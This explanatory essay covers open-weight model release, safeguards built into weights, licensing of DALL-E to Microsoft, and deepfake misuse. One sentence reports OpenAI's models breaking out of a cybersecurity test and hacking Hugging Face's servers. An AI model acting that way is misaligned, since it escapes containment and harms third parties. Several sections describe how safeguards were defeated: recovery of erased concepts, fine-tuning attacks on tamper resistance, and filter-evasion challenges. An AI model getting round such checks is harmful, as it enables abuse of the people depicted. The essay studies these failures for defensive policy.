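Stability AI said it hoped everyone would use the model in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner" and add to the technology. Its case for publishing the weights assumes that a large community will find more good uses than one company could, and the tools that appeared in the first week support this. People still on OpenAI's waitlist also benefited. Kapoor and colleagues add the political argument that a company alone decides what its closed model may do, whereas others can adapt an open model to different values.

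The most serious reply is that the people who enjoy these benefits are mostly not the people who suffer the harm. A woman whose former partner fakes intimate pictures of her gains nothing from a better Photoshop plug-in, and she had no chance to refuse. Willison was enthusiastic about the model but had a similar worry about artists. The developers had trained it on millions of copyrighted pictures without the artists' consent, and he saw it as a direct threat to their livelihoods. He compared using it to eating meat, which he also does although he understands the objections.

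Casper and colleagues think the release was a mistake. They point out that within five months of DALL-E 2's announcement, anyone could download a comparable model without OpenAI's protections. They blame Stability AI for publishing a model that people could easily misuse, and OpenAI for proving that such a model was possible, describing much of its method and saying almost nothing about the risk of imitation. They doubt that image generators offer much beyond entertainment, so they conclude that the benefits are unlikely to outweigh the harm to victims of sexual abuse.

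Calling Stable Diffusion a copycat is not entirely fair, because Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion in 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Even if OpenAI had kept its later work secret, the researchers behind Stable Diffusion would have had a promising method, though perhaps less money and investor interest.

Readers of the case study raised broader objections. One asked whether its argument would have condemned film in the 1910s, since film was mostly entertainment and governments could use it for propaganda. Another pointed out that society does not restrict cameras even though people use them for voyeurism. A third suggested that governments should punish people who make deepfake pornography instead of trying to control a general technology.

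These replies show that serious misuse alone cannot settle the question, because that standard would rule out too much. But the comparison with cameras is imperfect, because a voyeur has to get a camera near the victim, while someone with an image generator can use a photograph she posted years ago for her friends. Punishing the user is also harder when he works on his own computer and publishes anonymously.

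Casper and colleagues accept that somebody would probably have published such a model eventually, but reply "not this soon," because a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare. This may be their best argument, but its strength depends on the length of the delay. The Take It Down Act did not pass until 2025, and the EU's ban did not apply until December 2026, so a six-month delay would not have been long enough for either law to be in place first. It would still have spared some people harm during those months, but legislators might not have acted even by 2025 if the harm had not already become visible.

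## Can a model be made safe enough to publish?

Casper and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion to be released later, partly to give safety researchers time to prepare. Those researchers have since looked for ways to build safeguards into the weights, so that a model stays reasonably safe after strangers download it. Before deciding whether to publish a model, some developers have also begun to test what malicious users could do with it.

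### What a download leaves behind

A downloaded model comes without the checks that a company runs on its own servers, and users can delete any filter packaged with it, as they could with Stable Diffusion's. If they do, the only safeguards left are those learned in training, such as a language model's refusal of dangerous requests. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a newsletter article from December 2025, calls such guardrails "trivial to remove" from open-weight models.

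A developer can't recall the copies of a published model, so the model's safeguards have to withstand every attack anyone invents while those copies exist, including attacks unknown when the developer tested it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" but describes several problems in managing their risks as unsolved.

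### Leaving things out of the training data

A developer can filter harmful material out of the training data, since a model can't easily produce what it never learned. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after it published the first version. It trained the new model from scratch on images from LAION-5B, after using a classifier to remove those that looked pornographic. Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive, told users that an open model should not be able to draw both children and sexual scenes, since people could combine the two.

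Many users complained angrily that the model was worse at drawing people and no longer imitated popular artists such as Greg Rutkowski when a prompt named them. The second problem probably came from another change rather than the filter. Stability AI had also replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which processed the prompts in the first version, with a similar program trained on public data, and the replacement had learned less about many artists' names.

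Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a much looser filter, because the previous filter had removed many harmless pictures of people. Users who disliked both versions could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5, so filtering the newer model did little to protect anyone from people who already had the older one.

Nudity is also a poor candidate for this method because it is easier to restore than detailed scientific knowledge. A model trained on thousands of pictures of people in swimwear has already learned a great deal about bodies and skin, so a user may need only a small set of pictures to teach it the rest.

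In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering on language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and some on data without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

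The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology but about as well on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best existing safeguards added after training had withstood.

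This is the most encouraging result so far for people who want to publish models safely, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. An attacker with more data and money could train them further. The models were also small, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether someone could carry out an attack.

In the experiment, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore look up what its developer had left out. The filter also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers may need, and the developer can't make an exception for them later, as a company running a hosted model could.

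### Erasing a concept after training

Training a large model again is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from a finished one. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, published in 2023 by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, does this by reversing guidance, the exaggerated difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. To erase a concept y, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the network to predict

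ε̂(z, t) − η[ε̂(z, t, y) − ε̂(z, t)],

where both terms come from the original network, ε̂(z, t) is its prediction without a prompt, and η sets the strength of the effect. After this training, a prompt containing the concept moves the picture away from it. The method needs no new images, because the original network supplies everything the copy has to learn.

The researchers erased nudity, particular artists' styles and several kinds of object from Stable Diffusion. Erasing sexual content worked about as well as training on filtered data, at a tiny fraction of the cost. After they erased one artist's style, the model could still imitate others, though it imitated similar styles somewhat less well.

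The erasure was much less durable than these results suggested. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues examined seven methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from models treated with each one, without changing the weights. The methods had mostly broken the link between a word and a kind of picture, but the models could still generate the picture.

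A user can even restore an erased concept by accident. *Unstable Unlearning*, a 2024 paper by Suriyakumar and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on unrelated images sometimes brought the concept back. Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download open models, so a studio that adapts a model to its house style could undo a protection without knowing it existed.

Erasure can still be useful when a company runs the model on its own server, where users can't freely fine-tune it and other checks catch some of what erasure misses. In a published model, erasure mainly keeps people from seeing content they didn't ask for.

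### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist alteration. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published in 2024 by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, describes a method called TAR that includes simulated attacks in the training. At each stage, the program makes a copy of the language model and fine-tunes it as an attacker might. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. In simplified form, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

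H(A(θ)) + λL(θ),

where A(θ) is the model after an attack, H measures its harmful ability, L measures how badly the unattacked model does ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much ordinary performance matters. The second term is necessary because a model that can do nothing would resist every attack.

TAR's developers reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, while earlier ones had failed quickly. Adding the safeguards made the model do noticeably worse on tests of general knowledge.

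Other researchers then tested the claim. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR and a similar method could fail after small changes to the attack. In some cases, presenting the same training examples in a different random order was enough. The original experiments had shown only that the safeguards resisted particular attacks, but attackers can try as many variations as they like on their own computers.

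Filtering has lasted longest of the three methods in published tests, probably because an attacker has to add new information to the model instead of recovering information it already contains. None of the experiments justifies publishing a model that would be dangerous if its safeguards failed.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the safeguards and estimate how much harm the model could then do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

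The team trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises by writing and running code. They then compared these altered models with o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, and with open models from other developers.

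The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but the team thought the gain was too small to substantially advance what people could already do with open weights. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

This test is much more informative than asking the finished chatbot dangerous questions and counting refusals. It measures roughly what a skilled attacker could obtain, compares that with existing tools and applies a fixed threshold. But OpenAI ran the attack, chose the tests and set the threshold. A later attacker may have better training methods or more computing power, and by then OpenAI will be unable to withdraw the model.

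Comparing each new model with other open models can also let the danger grow large over many releases, because each release can look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's fixed threshold reduces this problem, provided the company doesn't raise the threshold as its models improve.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open models, had long been committed to publishing them. In an earlier account of its training methods, it wrote that it released all its model weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use or modification. When it published V3.2 in December 2025, the system card mentioned no safety tests before the release. The publication Transformer wrote that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer has to find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing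 its weights.

Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy for managing what it calls systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the most advanced models that companies offer only through controlled channels. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the three resulting levels.

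| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the safety assessments that apply to it |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of the risk, measures to reduce it, and approval by an ethics committee |
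| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a written internal record showing that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's red line |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best hosted model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scored 55 would be at L1, one that scored 70 at L2, and one that scored 85 at L3. Each ability gets its own level, so the same model could be at L1 for manipulation and L3 for hacking, and a mediocre overall ranking would not hide one dangerous ability.

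DeepSeek must also test, without the filters that protect its website and API, every model it considers publishing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). With the filters on, a test might show that the service refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether the downloaded model would refuse too. Testing without them shows how the model behaves as downloaded, but not what it could do after someone retrained it, which OpenAI tried to measure with gpt-oss.

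According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek also considers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so it distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but works badly for open weights, because anyone who has the weights may be able to change the model's tendencies by fine-tuning. Ability should therefore count for more when DeepSeek decides whether to publish.

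Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that, under the policy, permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not automatically allow the company to publish it for download. DeepSeek could therefore sell API access to a model that it judged too dangerous to release as a file. Inc. Russia adds that the company could delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

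For L2 models, DeepSeek will consider publishing in stages, which helps only if the first users don't pass on the file.

The levels apply the idea of marginal risk. If a better hacking model is already available for download, a weaker one probably adds little danger. But the standard changes whenever another company publishes a stronger model. In the example above, a model scoring 70 needs the committee's approval, but if a competitor releases one that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming safer. A weaker model can still add risk if it runs on a laptop while the stronger one needs a room full of chips.

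The red lines at L3 are meant to limit danger in absolute terms, but Actualno reports that DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's own management, security, legal, product and other teams, and it can choose whether to invite outside experts. At L3, the evidence for publication goes into an internal record, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

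DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy. The policy will be tested when the committee finds a model too risky to publish but customers want to download it. Customers who need to run a model on their own machines could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, so refusing to publish could cost DeepSeek business without keeping similar weights off the internet. But Alibaba and Tencent have released some advanced models with reduced hacking ability, which suggests that DeepSeek is not the only Chinese developer willing to give something up for safety.

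### The dispute of July 2026

Five months before DeepSeek's announcement, American companies argued publicly over whether their government should restrict open models. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. Reports followed that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies shared a position opposed to that of open-model advocates. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that make it harder for competitors to release models.

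Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, soon signed as well. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

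The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use, and because many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses that one company would miss. They add that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that each failure affects more people if everyone depends on a few models.

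On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by the company that it had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, stop companies from copying models on an industrial scale by using their answers, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

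The two sides therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Neither wanted a general ban, and both accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They disagreed mainly over whether wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers.

The signatories could point to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that a hosted commercial model's guardrails blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff as they investigated, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The open model was useful here, but the case is weaker evidence for publishing all capable models, because the company behind the hosted model could have solved the same problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access.

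Amodei gave the example of biology, where he worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A software company can write a security fix and send it to millions of computers within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The signatories may well be right about many kinds of hacking and wrong about biology, so it makes sense to judge each danger separately, as DeepSeek now proposes.

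Mandatory testing could produce evidence to settle part of this argument, and Amodei says the results should decide whether open models are riskier. But a pre-release test of an open model has to account for how people might modify it after release, and the tamper-resistance experiments show how easily testers can overestimate a safeguard. Someone would also have to decide which results should stop a release.

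Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which suggests that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. They may take a different view of a model that helps people make biological weapons, since it would endanger China too.

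### What the EU requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act already includes rules for open models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built and tested their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's structure and use, only has to meet the last two requirements.

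The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, an amount that only the largest models reach. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities justify it. The developer of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

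Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit a model to research or require some commercial users to pay. Stability AI requires larger businesses to buy a licence, so its recent models would probably not qualify.

Under the same guidelines, a company that alters a model takes on a developer's duties if the alteration uses more than roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Fine-tuning an image model on a few photographs takes far less. The threshold spares small businesses a great deal of paperwork, but it leaves the duties with the original developer, who can't see or correct the altered version.

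The EU's new ban on systems that make nonconsensual intimate images also covers open-source systems. Compliance is harder for these, because a filter that users can delete in a minute may not count as an adequate safety measure. If the Commission decides it doesn't, developers who publish image models will have to build safeguards into the weights, and the methods for doing so have been easy to undo so far. Developers might also argue that a file of weights is a model, not a complete AI system. If that argument succeeded, the ban would apply to whoever builds an application around the weights.

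## What does licensing a model to a large company change?

A licence can give one company much of the freedom that open weights give everyone to run the model as they like, but under a contract and usually for a fee. The contract has to specify whether the company receives the weights or only a private API to the developer's servers, which products may use the model, whether the company's competitors can have it too, and who writes the rules for end users.

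Where the model runs largely determines how much control the developer keeps, because a partner with its own copy can choose its own filters. Companies rarely publish licensing contracts, so outsiders must infer the terms from announcements and from what happens when something goes wrong.

### What Microsoft licensed in 2020

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a licence for GPT-3 on 22 September 2020, three months after OpenAI began selling access to the model through its API. OpenAI (2020) wrote that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services, and that nothing would change for API customers. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, a word that doesn't appear in OpenAI's post.

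Both descriptions can be right, because other companies could still use GPT-3 but could not get the same kind of access. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, said the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that it could build GPT-3 directly into its products. A start-up could send prompts to OpenAI's API and get text back, but could not work with the model itself. The spokesperson did not mention the weights, but to run GPT-3 Microsoft needed the weights as well as the code, or else a connection to servers that had them.

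The companies did not disclose the price, and Gizmodo got no immediate answer when it asked what else the exclusivity covered. Neither announcement said how long the licence would last or whether OpenAI could end it if Microsoft used GPT-3 harmfully.

Microsoft had also invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before and supplied the supercomputer that trained GPT-3. OpenAI's API ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so even a rival that was content with the API would have depended on Microsoft's computers. Gizmodo interpreted the deal as a way to shut out Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing, and this interpretation fits the terms that the two companies announced.

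### DALL-E in other companies' products

In October 2022, Microsoft announced that it would put DALL-E 2 into three products: Azure OpenAI Service, for invited businesses; Designer, a new graphics app for consumers; and Image Creator, which would be part of the search engine Bing.

Microsoft's *From Hot Wheels to handling content* describes how the first business customers used DALL-E 2 or were thinking of using it. Designers at the toy company Mattel asked it for an image of a scale model of a classic car, then erased the top of the car and told it to make the car a convertible. RTL Deutschland, a German media company, was considering personalised artwork for its streaming service. A sports fan might see a football match on the cover of a romantic comedy about a footballer, while someone who liked romance novels might see the couple kissing under the Eiffel Tower.

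Microsoft opened Image Creator as a limited preview in a few countries on 20 October, two weeks before OpenAI opened the DALL-E API to all its API customers. Ben-Zur (2022) wrote in *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun* that Microsoft was "intentionally taking our time" to learn from feedback before a wider release. Microsoft launched Image Creator more widely in March 2023, moved it to DALL-E 3 around the start of October, and later renamed it Copilot Designer (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns*, 2024).

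Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and illustrations, made a different sort of deal with OpenAI. It had supplied images to train DALL-E since 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shutterstock integrates DALL-E 2 for AI-generated art and launches contributor fund* (2022). On 25 October 2022, Shutterstock (2022) announced that it would expand the partnership, let its customers generate pictures from written descriptions, and set up a fund to pay artists for their contributions to AI datasets. Creative Collaboration's *Shutterstock partners with OpenAI to sell AI-generated artwork, compensate artists* (2022) reported that the service would use the DALL-E API.

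If Shutterstock used the model through OpenAI's API, it needed no copy of the model, and OpenAI kept the same control as over any other API customer. Shutterstock did have some bargaining power, because it owned or controlled images that OpenAI wanted for training. Microsoft had more, because it ran the model for Azure customers on its own cloud.

### Two layers of safeguards

John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told VentureBeat (2022) that "OpenAI has its layers and then we have additional layers on top". The table shows how the companies divided the work for DALL-E 2, according to Microsoft's announcements.

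| Safeguard | Who provided it |
|---|---|
| Removing explicit sexual and violent images from the training data | OpenAI |
| Rejecting prompts that break the rules | Microsoft in Azure; both companies in Image Creator |
| Preventing pictures of celebrities | Microsoft, in Azure |
| Removing sexual or gory pictures before the user sees them | Microsoft, in Azure |
| Writing the content policy for Image Creator | Microsoft |
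| Improving the model in response to complaints | OpenAI, with feedback from Microsoft |

A large partner can bring knowledge the developer lacks. Microsoft used what it had learned from problematic Bing searches to decide which prompts Image Creator should block, and few companies have seen as many searches.

A licensee's safeguards add to the developer's only if the developer's are still in place. In January 2024, OpenAI told GeekWire that some safeguards, such as filtered training data, were part of the DALL-E 3 model, while others, such as declining requests that named public figures, had been added to ChatGPT and the DALL-E API. A partner that took the model without those additions had to build its own.

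Within days of Microsoft's switch to DALL-E 3, users of the forum 4chan were making antisemitic propaganda with Image Creator despite Microsoft's replacement safeguards. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) counted 254 posts linking to the tool on one of the forum's boards in the first days of October. When Bellingcat asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson said that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3". Microsoft said that it was adding guardrails and that some people were using the technology in ways it had not intended.

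Bellingcat also gave the same prompts to three other image generators, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Leonardo AI. Image Creator produced explicit Nazi symbols more consistently than the others, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out. Weak filtering was part of the reason, but DALL-E 3 also followed complicated instructions better than its competitors, whether or not they involved offensive content, so the pictures that got past its filters were closer to what the user wanted.

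*Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler came closer to separating the model from the filters. He had a prompt, written by an artist, that made Image Creator produce realistic pictures of politicians and members of ethnic minorities with gruesome injuries. *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) reports that OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked the same prompt, as did all but one of about half a dozen competing services. The artist had developed the prompt by trial and error on Microsoft's tool, though, so it was likely to work best there. The test shows that the two companies' safeguards differed, but a fair comparison of their overall strength would need many prompts that nobody had tailored to either.

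Differences between OpenAI's filters and a partner's matter because people who want prohibited images can choose the service with weaker filters. Suppose 1,000 people each try once, and OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts while the partner's stop 90%. If half the people use each service, 5 succeed with OpenAI and 50 with the partner. If they all use the partner's service because they hear its filters are easier to fool, 100 succeed, and OpenAI cannot reduce that number by improving the filters on its own website.

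### Separate records

When a partner runs its own copy of a model, the partner may learn from misuse instead of the developer, as OpenAI did when it hosted GPT-3. Under Microsoft's privacy terms for Azure customers, OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the resulting text and images, and cannot use them to improve its models. Microsoft hosts the models itself, and they do not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API.

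Microsoft monitors this traffic for abuse. Software looks for signs of repeated violations and selects a sample of suspicious requests. Other programs review the sample, and Microsoft employees may then read it. Some customers can get approval to switch off the storage and human review. Automated checks may continue for these customers, and Microsoft can still restrict them if it detects severe or recurring abuse.

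Companies have good reasons to want these terms. A law firm or hospital may be willing to let Microsoft process confidential documents but not to let a second company see them. However, these terms also mean that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft sees the whole pattern of abuse. If OpenAI bans someone from ChatGPT, that person may be able to continue through an app that runs on Azure, where Microsoft has no record of the earlier violations.

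These terms apply to businesses that use models through Azure. The arrangement for Microsoft's consumer tools differed in at least one way, because Microsoft said in 2022 that it would regularly share feedback about Image Creator with OpenAI. Feedback is less informative than a full record of requests because it includes only the problems that somebody noticed and passed on.

### Reporting a fault

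The prompt that Fowler tested came from Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist who had been looking for gaps in Image Creator's filters. In early October 2023, he found that a version of the prompt could produce violent images of particular ethnic groups and well-known people. Microsoft had just begun offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found vulnerabilities in Bing's AI features, so he sent it the prompt.

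Microsoft rejected the report two days later because it did not meet the company's definition of a security vulnerability. McDuffie described the problem differently and was rejected again. Fowler then submitted the prompt himself, and Microsoft rejected that too. He also filled in a separate form for complaints about Bing's pictures and had received no answer a week later.

Fowler got a response after he called Microsoft's head of communications. On 27 November, the company told him that "there is more we could have done", and on 5 December it said that it had improved its safeguards. The original prompt stopped working, but in late December he could still get similar pictures by changing a few words. He asked why Microsoft did not at least use OpenAI's protections, and the company did not say.

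Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft who did not work on the image tools, ran into a similar difficulty from the inside. He believed he had found a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards. GeekWire's account, based largely on his letter and messages, gives the following sequence:

- On 1 December 2023, Jones reported the problem to his managers, who told him to use Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team there found no threat to Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested that he contact OpenAI through its website, and closed the case.
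- On 9 December, he sent the details to OpenAI. He says he received no reply.
- On 14 December, he published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted him to delete it, and he did.
- On 30 January 2024, he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state.

The companies disputed Jones's main technical claim. Microsoft said his techniques had not bypassed the filters in any of its image products, and that a senior manager had passed his report to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and found that the techniques did not bypass its own systems either. Outsiders could not check who was right, because responsible disclosure required Jones to keep his method private.

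He made a different and stronger complaint on 6 March, when he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, quotes an example from the FTC letter in which Copilot Designer, given only the words "car accident", sometimes added a sexualised picture of a woman. A user who typed those words was not trying to defeat a filter, so Microsoft could not blame this failure on misuse.

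Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. Microsoft again said it had recommended its internal reporting channels. Two days after the letters, Microsoft had blocked several prompts that led to disturbing pictures and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool still produced violent car crashes and images of Disney characters.

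In both cases, Microsoft did not treat a harmful picture as something its procedures for security faults should handle. A company that builds its own model could make the same mistake. The licence made it worse for Jones, because the security team could tell him to complain to another company. Only OpenAI could retrain DALL-E 3, but Microsoft could protect its own users without OpenAI's help by blocking a prompt, as it did in March, or by taking the tool offline. According to Jones's letter, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he had recommended taking it offline and Microsoft had "refused that recommendation".

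### The celebrity images of January 2024

Between Jones's first report and his letter to the FTC, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X and other sites. 404 Media traced them to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft had added protections to the tool by the following week.

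The evidence that Designer made the images that went viral is weaker than many accounts suggest. The people in the group used several tools, and GeekWire called the origin of the images unclear. Microsoft said it was investigating and had strengthened its systems "out of extreme caution", but it did not accept that its tool was responsible. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) explains that the research company Graphika linked the images to a 4chan challenge in which users competed every day for weeks to get past the filters on popular services. Their targets included Designer and DALL-E.

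So OpenAI's own safeguards also had to withstand the attack, and we cannot tell from the episode whether a version of Designer with ChatGPT's filters would have done better. Microsoft did show that it could change its product within days when it treated a problem as urgent. Jones argued that this was the kind of abuse he had warned about in December. His description of the danger seems fair, although nobody has established that the people who made the pictures used the method he reported.

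### Who answers for a harmful picture?

A person who appears in a fake image from Designer could complain to Microsoft, which runs the service, or to OpenAI, which trained the model. Each company can fix part of the problem and has a reason to think the other should act. OpenAI described Image Creator's safeguards as Microsoft's work in October 2023, and two months later Microsoft's security team referred Jones to OpenAI. Microsoft also tells users in its content policy not to create harmful material, which puts some of the responsibility on them.

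This division does not have to leave a gap. Microsoft chose to offer the tool to the public and could refuse any request, so it had the clearest duty to the people its service affected. OpenAI knew how the model behaved without ChatGPT's protections and could have told Microsoft which ones it needed to replace. Perhaps it did, since Ben-Zur wrote in 2022 that the companies were building, testing and reviewing safeguards together. If so, the failures of late 2023 are harder to excuse as a misunderstanding between them.

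Some of these problems would probably have arisen without a licence. Google owned both its Gemini chatbot and the image model inside it, but the chatbot still produced pictures of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. In February 2024, Google had to stop it from generating pictures of people while it worked on the fault. Microsoft kept Copilot Designer running, although nothing in the public terms of its partnership with OpenAI prevented it from suspending the tool. The licence therefore explains the confusion over Jones's reports better than it explains Microsoft's decision to keep the tool online.

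### Is a large partner worth having?

A large company can put a model in front of people who would never look for a research laboratory's website. Microsoft added Image Creator to its search engine, its browser and the Paint program in Windows. Businesses such as Mattel could use DALL-E 2 through a cloud service with security certifications and technical support. OpenAI got computing power on a scale that few other companies could supply. Reaching more people also makes mistakes more serious, and Fowler particularly objected that a tool that could produce images of mutilated bodies was on computers that children use.

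Size should also make a company careful, because a large company has a valuable reputation and more money than a start-up to spend on reviewers. The Microsoft cases only partly support this argument. McDuffie's reports had no effect until a journalist telephoned, and the changes to Designer and Copilot Designer followed bad publicity. A company's concern for its reputation protects people best from faults that become public. These cases may not be typical, however, since we know about them because journalists wrote about them. Microsoft may have fixed other faults after ordinary complaints without any press coverage.

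A large partner may also be in a hurry. O'Brien writes that public excitement about DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT put commercial pressure on Microsoft and on Google, which had withheld its own image models in 2022. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies faked images, told The Washington Post that companies were thinking, "We can't miss the boat here." This pressure plausibly explains why Microsoft put DALL-E 3 into a free public tool before its filters were adequate, but no internal record has confirmed it. The slow start in October 2022 suggests that Microsoft could be patient when it had fewer close competitors.

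A less visible drawback is that the developer can come to depend on the licensee. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor as well as its licensee, and OpenAI trained its models and ran its API on Microsoft's computers. A developer in that position would find it hard to threaten to withdraw its model, even if the contract allowed it. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, because it was building products around a model that only OpenAI could retrain. The arrangement also concentrated control of a leading model in two companies that had strong reasons not to criticise each other in public.

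A better contract could reduce some of these risks by requiring the partner to block at least what the developer's own products block, and to test this before launch with a shared set of prompts. This requirement would have caught McDuffie's prompt, which OpenAI's version of DALL-E 3 already refused. The contract could also require whichever company receives a complaint to pass it on within a few days and tell the sender who is dealing with it. But if the filters were identical, a wording that got past one would get past them all, so a partner would still need some checks of its own.

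## Does limiting early access to a few users help?

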